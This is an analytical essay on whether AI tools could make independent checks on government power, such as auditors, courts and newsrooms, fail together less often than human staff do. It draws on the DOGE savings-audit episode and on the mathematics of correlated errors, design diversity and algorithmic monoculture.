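# Whether AI could make society's checks on power more independent than human staff do

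## The claim and the kinds of independence it concerns

Courts, legislatures, auditors, inspectors, newsrooms and watchdog groups are checks on power because each can expose, correct or block its misuse. Having several checks protects the public best when they do not all make the same mistake. Their staff tend to make the same mistakes when they share a party, a school, a career or a source of information. One claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) could reduce the influence of these ties, so that checks using AI would share fewer mistakes than checks that rely on human staff alone.

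### One savings figure and the bodies that checked it

In February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump had set up the month before, began posting its savings on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. The first itemized list came to about $16 billion. Almost half of that came from a single Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) contract that DOGE listed at $8 billion but that was actually worth $8 million.

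The New York Times caught this in about a day. Its reporters looked up the contract's history in the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), the government's central database of contracts, for an article that also ran as the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DOGE claimed it saved $8 billion in one contract* (2025). NPR also checked a federal procurement database and found that agencies had not yet terminated or closed out just over half of the listed contracts, which accounted for $6.5 billion of the claimed savings, according to MPR News' *DOGE released data about federal contract savings. It doesn’t add up* (2025). The watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense pointed to errors and double counting when the page first appeared, according to its *DOGE’s Wall of Receipts Doesn’t Add Up*.

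The legislature split along party lines. Four months later, a House subcommittee held a hearing on "locking in" the cuts. The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2025), the Republican majority's account, treats the savings as real. One witness warned that most of the reductions would save nothing unless Congress legislated, but that warning was about whether the savings would last, and the account records no challenge to the arithmetic. The chairwoman cited $180 billion, as MeriTalk's *House DOGE Panel Chair Calls for Steeper Spending Cuts* reports. Meanwhile, two Democratic senators, Gary Peters and Richard Blumenthal, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the numbers, according to Freking (2026) in *DOGE overstated savings on federal ‘receipts’ website, auditors find*. This is what one would expect if party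 is a common cause, meaning one influence that makes several checks err together, though a single episode can't establish that it is.

GAO's audit ran from June 2025 to August 2026. By then the page listed $110 billion in claimed savings from contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that DOGE had not used its own stated method for most of the contract savings, and that it had given too little information to verify the method behind 96 percent of the grant savings. Of the 264 leases on the page, 108 were already set to end before DOGE existed. The page also counted $1.7 billion in savings from a Defense Department contract that nobody had ended or reduced.

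Several checks worked, at different speeds, and one part of the legislature did not. But the newspaper, the broadcaster and the auditor all relied on the same family of federal records. FPDS itself had listed the ICE contract at $8 billion from September 2022 until January 22, 2025, less than four weeks before DOGE posted its list. If nobody had corrected the entry, the lookup that exposed the mistake would have confirmed it. The reporters might still have been suspicious, since ICE had spent only $2.5 million on the contract and $8 billion is close to the whole budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But they and everyone else who opened the same record would have had to notice that.

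### Formal independence and error independence

Independence here refers to two different properties. Formal independence means separate appointment, budget, management and legal powers. The New York Times and GAO are formally independent of DOGE and of each other. Error independence means that one check's mistake does not make another check's mistake on the same matter more likely. An uncorrected FPDS entry would have damaged error independence without affecting formal independence.

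Software engineers have worked with this distinction for a long time, because they pay outside teams to find faults that the builders missed. Their reference standard is IEEE 1012, on verification and validation (checking that a product meets its specification, and that it does what its users need). IEEE (2025), the engineering association behind it, published the current edition in August 2025. The field separates independence along three axes, which the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* defines at some length:

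- Technical independence: the reviewers took no part in building the system, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools.
- Managerial independence: they sit in a separate organisation and decide for themselves what to examine, by what methods, on what schedule, and which problems to pursue.
- Financial independence: someone outside the development organisation controls their budget, so that nobody can starve an unwelcome review.

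One can read all three off an organisation chart, a budget and a staff list. They are stand-ins for what the client wants, which is a reviewer who doesn't miss the same problems as the builder. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that AI breaks the link between these facts and that goal. Two organisations can be separate in all three respects and still license the same model, adapt the same underlying model, or use models trained on the same public text. They then meet the standard but share blind spots. Ghanem's central proposition is that builder, defender and tester fail together when they draw on one family of models. He calls this a hypothesis and says nobody has yet measured it across all three roles. His subject is software security, so applying the argument to auditors and courts is a further step.

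The older definitions do address some of the risks of shared tools and culture. The National Academies' text says that teams often have to share tools, and that reviewers should test any shared tool separately in case it masks errors. It also warns that a review team inside the developer's own company is prone to errors of omission, because both teams share a corporate culture. NASA's *SWE-141*, a handbook entry on the same practice, describes technical independence mostly in terms of reviewers who had no part in the development and bring a new perspective. An oversight body that read only the short version could buy the same AI system as the agency it oversees and still believe it had kept its technical independence.

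Separation can also hinder communication between reviewers and the people they review. The Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the further a review team is from the developers, the longer its findings take to reach them. In a more severe case, DOGE never answered GAO's questions, so GAO could not establish how DOGE had arrived at many of its figures.

### Why only shared mistakes matter

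Two checks that both report $8 million for an $8 million contract agree because the contract is worth that amount, and their agreement does no harm. The harm comes when both report $8 billion, because neither check then exposes the other's error. If only one is wrong, or they are wrong in different ways, the discrepancy signals that somebody should look again.

Raw agreement is therefore a poor guide to error independence. Two judges who are each right 95 percent of the time must agree on at least 90 percent of cases, even if they never once make the same mistake. The useful quantity is the error correlation, written ρ, which runs from 0 when two judges' mistakes are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. If each of two checks misses a share $m$ of the inflated figures put before it, the share that slips past both is

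$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

If $m$ is 10 percent and ρ is 0, one inflated figure in a hundred gets past both checks. The rate rises to 3.7 in a hundred when ρ is 0.3, and to ten when ρ is 1, the same as with a single check. ρ also gives an effective number, the count of fully independent judges that a correlated group is worth. Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts, which would give 3.7 when ρ is 0.3. His point that independence is a property of a pair is the one that matters for the claim. An auditor's model may be independent of the newsroom's but closely tied to the ministry's.

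The claim is also comparative, so AI only has to bring ρ below the human baseline (the existing error correlation among checks staffed by people), not to zero.

### Some terms

A language model is a computer program that predicts what text is likely to come next, given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the program's predictions fit an enormous body of writing. Further training makes it follow instructions, so a user can give it a press release and a budget report and ask whether the release matches the report.

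Many companies keep a model's weights, its trained parameters, on their own machines and sell access. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so an audit office can keep a copy on its own computers that no supplier can change or withdraw. A base model is a general model from which people make more specialised versions, usually by fine-tuning. This means training the base model further on an institution's own material or standards, which adjusts the existing weights instead of building a new model from scratch.

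### The four routes

The claim rests on four separate proposals, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

The simplest kind of independence is variety among open-weight models. If an audit office runs one model, a court another and a newsroom a third, no single model's blind spot affects all three. This depends on whether models with different names make different mistakes. Ghanem doubts that changing vendors adds much independence. He lists six layers that two systems can share: training text, model lineage, the training procedure and vendor, surrounding tools and data sources, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Choosing a different vendor addresses the shared training procedure and vendor, and part of the shared lineage, but it does nothing about a wrong entry in a federal database that every system consults.

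A second proposal is to fine-tune a model for each institution. An auditor could use auditing standards and past reports, a court its own precedents, and an inspectorate its case files. Each model would then detect the issues that matter to its institution, just as a lawyer and an accountant notice different things in the same contract. But if all these models are built from one base model, fine-tuning may change what each one focuses on without correcting the base model's systematic errors.

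Inside a single check, staff could also build an ensemble, in which several models judge the same case separately and a rule combines their answers. The designer can choose members whose mistakes differ, including tools that are not language models. For example, DOGE's page listed lease savings of $113 million, but GAO found that the individual entries added up to $53.5 million. A few lines of ordinary code would have caught the discrepancy, and such code doesn't share a language model's error patterns. If every check adopts the same well-made ensemble, though, each becomes more accurate and the mistakes that remain are the same everywhere.

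The last route brings in people and organizations that previously lacked the resources to check those in power. Delaware LIVE's *AI gives citizens a new way to check what government tells them* describes a small news outlet that gave an AI tool the governor's two-page press release on $117 million of efficiency savings, along with the 79-page report behind it. The comparison showed that the $117 million consisted of planning estimates, not savings recorded in state budgets. The press release had called the figure estimated, so it was not false. CoastTV, another local newsroom, made much the same point in *Delaware GEAR report identifies $117 million in estimated government savings*, which doesn't mention AI, so the tool was evidently not needed to find the caveat. It may have reduced the work of finding it, which is all that this route requires. The comparison only tested one government document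 against another, so it would not have caught a mistake in the long report.

### Replacing, advising and adding

How strong the claim is depends heavily on what the AI does inside the check.

When AI replaces staff, both the habits they shared and the ways they differed are lost. The error correlation between two checks, ρ, then becomes the error correlation between two AI systems. If both checks run the same model on the same records, ρ could be far higher than it was among people. This is an example of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or closely similar models. The claim is most ambitious when AI replaces staff, because it requires the models to be more diverse than the people they replace.

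When AI advises and a person decides, Ghanem thinks the weakest part of the usual case for human oversight is the assumption that the person is an independent safeguard. He expects a person's mistakes to overlap less with a model's than two models' mistakes do with each other, because people and models learn in such different ways. But a reviewer who reads the model's verdict before forming a view has already lost some of that advantage. He points to experiments in which people relied less on the machine when they had to commit to a judgement before seeing its answer. So whether reviewers make a judgement before or after seeing the model's answer may matter as much as which model the office chooses.

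Suppliers are also offering AI in an advisory role. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI promises government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits, and says that AI should "strengthen, not replace" human judgment. The bodies keep control of their evidence and findings, which protects formal independence but doesn't ensure error independence when one company equips many checks at once. OpenAI does say that the tools will work with other models where feasible.

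The claim is easiest to defend when AI is added as an extra judge. Suppose a human check misses 10 percent of inflated figures, a new AI judge misses 30 percent, and an alarm from either is enough to start an inquiry. Together they miss 3 percent if their errors are independent, about 6 percent if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.2, and nearly the full 10 percent if ρ is 0.5. Adding the AI never increases the misses if people keep working as carefully as before, but they may become less careful once a usually reliable machine is also checking. It will increase false alarms. It also doesn't make the existing human checks more independent of each other, though it gives the public another chance of catching what those checks miss.

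### What each kind of evidence can show

A direct test would give several real checks on power the same cases, all with known right answers. Each check would judge the cases once with human staff and once with AI, and researchers would count how often the checks got the same case wrong under each arrangement. Most of the available evidence covers only part of this test.

We can use theory to work out what follows from a given ρ, including how quickly extra judges stop helping, but not to find the value of ρ among auditors or among models. Records of human decisions provide evidence about the human baseline, but the correct verdict in a court case is seldom known, so it is hard to tell whether judges agree because they share a bias or because the case was clear.

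Benchmarks, which are standard test sets with known answers, let researchers identify exactly which questions two models both get wrong and whether they chose the same wrong answer. But the questions tend to resemble an exam more than an audit. In engineering experiments, a researcher changes one thing, such as the base model or the mix of models in an ensemble, and observes whether joint failures fall. This supports causal conclusions about the task and models tested. Experiments that compare AI with human professionals come closest to testing the claim. Many of them measure which is more accurate, though, and a more accurate judge can still share all of its remaining mistakes with other judges.

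Case reports like the one from Delaware show that something is possible, but not how many attempts failed or what would have happened without the tool. Surveys and purchasing records can show which models the checks use, and therefore whether a common cause is present, but they contain no information about mistakes. Two offices with the same supplier might use its model for different work, and two with different suppliers might unknowingly use versions of the same base model.

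## Theory: when several checks fail together

The harm from correlated mistakes depends on whether the separate judgements are combined, so the two cases need different calculations. Three appeal judges combine their votes into one decision, and an audit office that runs several models might combine their scores. A newspaper and an auditor reach separate conclusions, and the public is safe if either one raises the alarm.

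### Pooled judgements and the effective number

The usual argument for pooling judgments is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and votes independently, then adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, with a probability that approaches 100 percent. For example, if five independent voters are each right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 94 percent of the time.

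To see what happens without independence, take $n$ judges who each estimate some figure, whose errors all have the same variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared size of the error), and any two of whom have errors that correlate at ρ. Independent errors tend to cancel, so averaging them divides the variance by $n$. Correlated errors cancel only in part, and the variance of the average is $\sigma^2(1 + (n-1)\rho)/n$. That equals the variance from a smaller number of independent judges, which is the effective number:

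$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to panels of language models. As a panel grows, its effective number of judges approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that this reduction applies to correct votes too, so a unanimous verdict from ten correlated judges is much weaker evidence than it looks.

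The formula treats every pair of judges alike, which is sometimes reasonable. Kohli also used a method that doesn't need this assumption and got almost the same answer for nine models (2.16 against 2.18). In other groups, some clusters of judges have errors that are much more closely correlated than the average. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, found that the errors of COVID-19 forecasting models correlated at about 0.60 on average, but at 0.82 within three clusters of similar models. The official combination of dozens of such forecasts was only 1 percent more accurate than the best single model.

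Suppose six human judges have errors that correlate at 0.5. Together they are worth 1.71 independent judges, while six AI models whose errors correlate at 0.77 are worth 1.24. The 0.5 is an assumption. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured the 0.77 as an average among three models on forecasting questions, so applying it to auditors or courts is also only illustrative.

A group of three people and three models does better than six of either if the people's errors are unrelated to the models'. Three of these people are worth 1.5 independent judges and three of these models are worth 1.18, so the people's average has 0.67 times the variance of a single judge and the models' average has 0.85 times. An equal average of the two groups has a quarter of the sum of those variances, or 0.38, which makes the mixed six worth 2.64 independent judges. If each person's errors instead correlate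 with each model's at some level $r$, the variance becomes $(0.67 + 0.85 + 2r)/4$. The advantage over six people disappears once $r$ reaches about 0.41.

This result is very sensitive to the correlation one assumes among the people. Spiro cites earlier work that puts it at only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Here is the same calculation for several assumed values, with the models kept at 0.77:

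| Assumed ρ among people | Six people are worth | Three people and three models are worth, if the groups' errors are unrelated | Correlation between the groups at which the advantage ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 2.64 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 2.40 | 2.90 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 3.00 | 3.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 3.21 | no advantage to begin with |

When the correlation between people's errors is 0.1, replacing three of the six people with three models makes the group worse, even though the models' errors are uncorrelated with the people's. This is because the office loses three fairly independent people. If it kept all six and added the three models, the group would be worth 5.18 independent checkers with the best weights (4.00 from the people plus 1.18 from the models).

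### When one alarm is enough

The closest engineering parallel to having both a newspaper and an auditor is a nuclear plant's protection system. In *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky describe plants with several parallel channels, each of which reads the plant's data separately and can trigger a safe shutdown by itself. Harm occurs only if every channel misses the same danger.

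A simple model of this has five checks that each miss a share $q$ of the cases of misuse. With probability $c$, one common cause decides all five, so they all catch the case or all miss it. Otherwise they err independently. The probability that all five miss is

$$P = cq + (1-c)q^5$$

Any two of these checks have errors that correlate at exactly $c$, so $c$ plays the part of ρ. With assumed inputs the results are:

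- $q$ = 0.2 and $c$ = 0.5: all five miss 10.0 percent of cases.
- $q$ = 0.2 and $c$ = 0.77: 15.4 percent.
- $q$ = 0.1 and $c$ = 0.77: 7.7 percent.

With $q$ = 0.2 and $c$ = 0.5, two checks both miss 12 percent of cases and five all miss 10.0 percent, whereas five fully independent checks would all miss only 0.03 percent. Nearly all of the joint misses among the five come from the term $cq$, which doesn't depend on the number of checks, so a thousand would do hardly any better than five. After the first few checks, adding another of the same kind barely reduces joint misses, while lowering $c$ or $q$ still reduces them.

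Checks that are more accurate but more correlated can therefore fail together less often. In this example, raising $c$ from 0.5 to 0.77 still reduces joint failures if each check's miss rate falls from 20 percent to below about 13 percent. In the 7.7 percent case, the public is better protected even though the checks are less independent, so it would be correct to say that AI makes checks fail together less often, but not that it makes them more independent.

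When any one check can raise the alarm, independence also leads to more false accusations, which somebody has to sort through. Suppose each of the five checks wrongly accuses 5 percent of the innocent. If their errors are independent, 23 percent of the innocent face at least one accusation, compared with 14 percent if $c$ is 0.5.

With more than two checks, ρ alone doesn't determine how often they all miss. The formula above assumes an all-or-nothing common cause. If cases instead vary smoothly in difficulty (modeled here with a beta distribution), with the same average miss rate of 20 percent and the same ρ of 0.5, five checks all miss 5.9 percent of cases instead of 10.0 percent. Measurements of pairwise correlation, the most common kind, therefore leave the rate of joint failure fairly uncertain. A direct count of the cases that every check missed is better evidence where one exists.

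### Why separate work still produces shared mistakes

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software safe by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on the output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why the teams' mistakes need not be independent, even if the teams never speak to each other.

They imagine a whole population of programmers who could have written the program. For each possible input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of those programmers whose version would fail on it, which amounts to the difficulty of that input. Choose two programmers at random, with no contact between them. On any given input, both versions fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all the inputs that turn up in use, this gives

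$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the value expected under independence, and the second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not 0.25, even though neither coin influences the other.

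Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and each check on power misses 5 percent of the easy cases and 35 percent of the hard ones. Its average miss rate is 20 percent. If two such checks failed independently, both would miss 4 percent of cases, but in this example both miss 6.25 percent. The correlation between their errors is only 0.14, yet with five such checks, the probability that all of them miss is about eight times what it would be if they failed independently.

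So we should expect two offices to err together even if they have separate buildings, budgets and staff, and no contact, because some misuse is hard for anybody to spot. Under a distribution of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee made up but thought realistic, an engineer who assumed that versions fail independently would order five to get the chance of failure below one in a billion, but would need seventeen.

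The theory seems to hold, at least in software. In the best-known test, the Knight–Leveson experiment of 1986, separately written programs failed together much more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, attribute shared failures partly to ambiguous specifications, which programmers with similar training tend to misread in the same way. Auditors could likewise make the same mistake if an accounting standard defined "savings" vaguely. However, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), *Modelling software design diversity*, concludes that building diverse versions does improve reliability somewhat. It found no agreement on how much, because the amount of dependence is hard to measure.

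The more hopeful theory is that of Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They drop the assumption that all versions come from one population and let the teams use different methods, so that each method has its own pattern of difficulty. If methods A and B have difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

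Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods then miss the same case less often than independent methods would. In the illustration with easy and hard cases, if every case that is hard for one method is easy for the other, each method still misses 20 percent of cases on average, but only 1.75 percent are missed by both.

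This is the strongest theoretical support for the claim. In these terms, Ghanem's view that people and models tend to make different mistakes is an assumption that the covariance between their errors is low, which the mathematics does not establish.

Opposite methods also work better against people who hide things. The averages above assume that easy and hard cases are equally common, but a minister who knows what the auditors find hard will produce only hard cases. Two similar checks would then both miss 12.25 percent of them (0.35 squared), nearly double the earlier figure. Two checks with opposite weaknesses would still both miss only 1.75 percent, because cases that are hard for one are easy for the other.

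Shared training data is one reason to expect models to fail on the same cases. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how often all $k$ models in a group get the same case wrong. If the models learned from separate data and each gets a given case wrong with probability $q$, they all get it wrong with probability $q^k$. If they learned from one dataset, the probability depends on why they err. When a model fails because of chance events in its own training, training again on the same data can produce a model that gets the case right. But if the dataset contains nothing about that kind of case, every model trained on it may fail in the same way, however many there are.

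Suppose one type of fraud makes up one in a thousand cases. A random training set of a thousand cases will contain no example of it 37 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes about 4,600 cases. An institution's own case files could therefore be valuable if they contain examples that the public training text lacks.

### Majorities and shared evidence

Courts and committees often decide by majority. If their members' errors are correlated, adding members can make the group miss more cases, even when each member is usually right. This can't happen with checks that each raise the alarm separately. Eckhardt and Lee consider a set of inputs on which 60 percent of programmers would fail, while everybody succeeds on the rest. Suppose judges fail in the same pattern, and the misleading cases are a tenth of the total. One judge then misses 6 percent of all cases. A panel of five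 deciding by majority misses 6.8 percent, and a very large panel misses nearly 10 percent, because the wrong answer reliably wins the vote on the misleading cases.

Krishna Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, worked out how much correlation a majority can tolerate. His result is that independence isn't necessary, and that a majority still does better than its average member if the average correlation between votes is low enough. For a large group whose members are each right with probability $p$, his limit comes to

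$$\rho < \left(\frac{p - 0.5}{p}\right)^2$$

At $p$ = 0.8 the limit is 0.14. A majority is guaranteed to do better than one member when the correlation is within the limit, and may still do better when it is above. In the example of the misleading cases, the limit is 0.22 and the actual correlation is 0.57, so the guarantee does not apply.

In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004), Franz Dietrich and Christian List consider jurors who all hear the same testimony. The jurors may interpret it independently, but that doesn't help if the testimony is misleading. As the jury grows, its verdict approaches the best reading of the evidence, which is not necessarily the truth, so its accuracy can never exceed the probability that the evidence supports the correct verdict.

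The federal contract database from the DOGE episode is evidence of this sort. Suppose that 3 percent of its entries are wrong in a way that a reader can't detect, and that five checks rely on it and each independently miss 20 percent of the remaining cases. All five will fail together in a little over 3 percent of cases, about a hundred times as often as they would with a perfect database. Having a different person or an AI read the database doesn't help, but evidence from another source does, such as bank payments or a call to the contractor. AI could reduce shared mistakes here by making it easier for a check to consult a second source.

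### Better for each office, worse for all of them

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows why offices might use shared tools even if those tools were bad for them. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. A firm can make its own list using human judgement, or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list.

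They prove that there can be an algorithm which each firm should adopt whatever the other does, and yet the two firms would hire better people in total if both kept to human judgement. The proof needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the top name on a list is still better on average than the second name on it. The firm that hires second then gains from a fresh look at the candidates, which a shared list doesn't give it.
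- The firm that hires second does better when the firm that went first used a less accurate list, since a good candidate is then more likely to remain.

The harm from sharing an algorithm is often small. In one of the paper's examples with three candidates, the shared algorithm lowers the total quality of hiring by about 4 percent, and in an example with three firms, each firm averages 0.551 instead of 0.552. The harm also doesn't always occur. In one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference, and in another, the second firm can do better by using the same list as its rival. A shared algorithm that was nearly perfect would do no harm.

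The theorem concerns competition to hire, so it doesn't carry over directly to checks on power. The nearest parallel is probably two inspectorates that use the same risk score to choose whom to inspect, and so neglect the same firms. But the underlying problem, that each body chooses a tool for its own accuracy, also appears in the model of the five checks. Suppose that each check buys the same AI system, which cuts its miss rate from 20 to 15 percent and raises $c$ from 0.5 to 0.77. Each check now misses a quarter fewer cases and would be right to report an improvement. But the share of cases that all five miss rises from 10.0 to 11.6 percent, which no office would notice from its own records.

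Two more recent papers reach less worrying conclusions. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that the risk in that setting doesn't seem grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system need not be worse than separate ones, because it could combine the estimates that different firms would have made and do at least as well as those firms. The paper's simulations of hiring support this.

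This is a good objection to treating variety as an end in itself. If all five checks use one shared system, $c$ is 1 and the public's risk is that system's miss rate. Against five human checks with $q$ = 0.2 and $c$ = 0.5, the shared system does better if it misses fewer than 10 percent of cases. It would also be a single target for anyone who wanted to learn what it misses, and the hiring simulations weren't built to measure that danger.

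### What the claim has to satisfy

The claim needs different things to be true depending on what the AI does:

- If AI replaces staff, ρ has to fall below the human baseline for the checks to count as more independent. For the public to be safer, roughly the product of ρ and the miss rate has to fall, which is a different test and may be easier to pass.
- If people and models share the work, the correlation between the two groups has to be low, and how low depends on how correlated the people already are. It could be as high as 0.41 in the illustration with ρ = 0.5 among people, but there was almost no room when that figure was 0.2.
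- Different models, or differently tuned ones, have to find different cases hard. This has to hold for the misuse that somebody is trying to hide, and a low average correlation over ordinary cases doesn't establish it.
- At least one check needs evidence that the others don't rely on. Otherwise errors in the common record put a floor under the joint miss rate that no choice of model can lower.
- Someone has to be able to act on a single alarm. In a majority vote, the one check that noticed the problem loses.

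## Records of human decisions: how alike human-staffed checks already are

Whether AI could make checks on power more independent depends heavily on how independent they are now. Courts and legislatures publish detailed records of their members' votes, which show how often members agree but seldom whether they were right. Economic forecasters' records are more useful here because researchers can eventually compare the forecasts with the outcomes and count the mistakes.

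### Party

US federal appeals courts normally decide cases in panels of three judges, assigned more or less at random. In *Are Judges Political?* (2006), Sunstein, Schkade and colleagues coded about 19,000 votes from some 6,400 published decisions in areas of law where ideology might matter. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents cast liberal votes 52 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for Republican appointees. The gap was wider in some areas, such as affirmative action, and absent in others, such as criminal appeals. The party of the other two judges on the panel mattered about as much as the judge's own.

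The 12-point gap is real but small. If half the appeals judges come from each party, party accounts for only about 1.5 percent of the variance in their votes in this sample. Much of the rest presumably comes from differences between the cases.

Congress looks far more partisan. The usual measure, the party-unity score, is how often members side with their own party on votes where most Democrats oppose most Republicans. In recent Congresses, the average member of either party has sided with their party on about 90% or more of these votes. But the score leaves out votes on which the parties agreed, so it exaggerates how predictable Congress is overall.

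Party loyalty can also keep members of different parties from making the same mistake. When two parties vote as opposing blocs on a yes-or-no question with a right answer, members of one party share an error that members of the other avoid. In the terms of Littlewood and Miller's model of software failures, the covariance between the two parties' errors is negative, which is the best case for catching misuse.

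So the effect of party on a pair of checks depends on who controls them. Suppose that a check misses 30 percent of misuse by officials of the party that controls it and 5 percent of misuse by the other side, and that two checks otherwise err independently. If the governing party controls both, they both miss 9 percent of the government's misuse. If each party controls one, they both miss 1.5 percent. An election could therefore change the rate of joint failure sixfold without altering a single law or budget. (The numbers are invented, and a hostile check will also make more false accusations.)

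No single human baseline holds for every country and year. A US president often faces at least one chamber run by the other party. In a parliamentary system, the government usually has a majority in the legislature, so party ties tend to weaken the legislature's check on it year after year. Some legislatures have rules to compensate. In Britain, an opposition member must chair the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending.

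### Schools and careers

Shared schooling is easy to document. *Elitist Britain* (2019), a report by the Sutton Trust and the Social Mobility Commission, found that 65 percent of senior judges, 59 percent of the civil servants who run government departments and 44 percent of newspaper columnists had attended private schools, compared with 7 percent of the population. In the United States, eight of the nine Supreme Court justices sitting at the end of 2022 had attended law school at Harvard or Yale.

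It is much harder to show that such people make the same mistakes. Clarence Thomas and Sonia Sotomayor both went to Yale Law School but regularly vote on opposite sides. Hassell, Holbein and Miles tested journalists more systematically in *There is no liberal media bias in which news stories political journalists choose to cover* (2020). They found that most political journalists lean left, but when they offered journalists a story about a candidate whose ideology they varied at random, they found no sign that conservatives got less interest. Although the study covers only which stories journalists choose, not how they write them, a shared political leaning evidently doesn't always lead journalists to omit the same stories.

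Conversely, mixing people of different backgrounds seems to do little to make their errors cancel. Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett had participants complete nine judgement tasks, such as predicting the points scored in a football game, and averaged the answers in groups of eight. Socially diverse groups were only marginally more accurate, according to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group’s predictions*. People of similar background can think quite differently, so counting private schools or law degrees may reveal a possible common cause of errors but give little indication of its strength.

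### Agreement without a known answer

Votes have a more basic weakness as evidence, which a little algebra makes clear. Suppose two bodies each answer yes or no on the same cases, and each is wrong in a share $m$ of them. Whenever they disagree, exactly one is wrong. If they disagree in a share $d$ of cases, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = m - \frac{d}{2}$$

The record supplies $d$ but not $m$. Take two bodies that disagree in 10 percent of cases:

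- If each is wrong 5 percent of the time, they are never wrong together, and their error correlation is slightly negative (−0.05).
- If each is wrong 15 percent of the time, they are both wrong in 10 percent of cases, and the correlation is 0.61.
- If each is wrong 30 percent of the time, they are both wrong in 25 percent of cases, and the correlation is 0.76.

All three pairs have identical voting records. Later reversals don't establish which pair is which, because the higher court can also be wrong. People could learn about error from the party split over the DOGE savings only because someone could compare the claimed figures with actual government spending.

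### Forecasters, whose mistakes can be counted

The best long record of professional forecasters' errors is probably the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, used its forecasts from 1968 to 2023, when each survey had about 38 participants. They drew thousands of random groups of each size, averaged each group's forecasts, and tracked how quickly the squared error fell as the groups grew. They used that rate to work out ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors.

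For economic growth, ρ was between 0.80 and 0.84, depending on how far ahead the economists forecast, and for inflation it was between 0.58 and 0.65. By the effective-number formula, the shortest-range forecasts of 38 economists are equivalent to those of about 1.2 independent economists on growth and 1.7 on inflation. Nearly all of the benefit of averaging came from the first five economists.

Diebold and colleagues prove that their method for estimating a single ρ recovers the average covariance between forecasters divided by their average variance, whether or not all pairs are alike. So ρ is a sound average even if some economists form like-minded clusters, and the close fit of their curve isn't evidence that there are no such clusters.

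These numbers are far above the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives for human forecasters. Spiro credits that range to a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, and uses it to conclude that language models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's. An earlier manuscript of that paper, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), measures how much averaging people's estimates helps, not how correlated their errors are. The group average had 37 percent less error than a typical member in 40 sets of laboratory estimates, and 21 percent less among professional economists.

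The groups had about 35 people on average. If their errors were roughly normal, similar in size and correlated at 0.1 to 0.3, averaging should have cut the error by about 43 to 65 percent. The laboratory gain was somewhat below that, and the economists' gain was well below it. The laboratory sets varied a good deal, so some of the 40 probably do fit the 0.1 to 0.3 range, but the range describes professionals poorly.

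*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) works out the theory of dependent sources but does not measure how dependent real experts are.

Lay people can be just as correlated as the economists, so the data and models that professionals share are only part of the explanation for the economists' high correlation. Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, asked participants at a European university for the dates of 40 historical events. Among those who got no special instructions, errors correlated at 0.16 on average. When another group estimated the chances of each result in 48 World Cup football matches, the correlation was 0.90, presumably because everyone relied on the same team reputations. The task seems to affect the correlation at least as much as the profession does.

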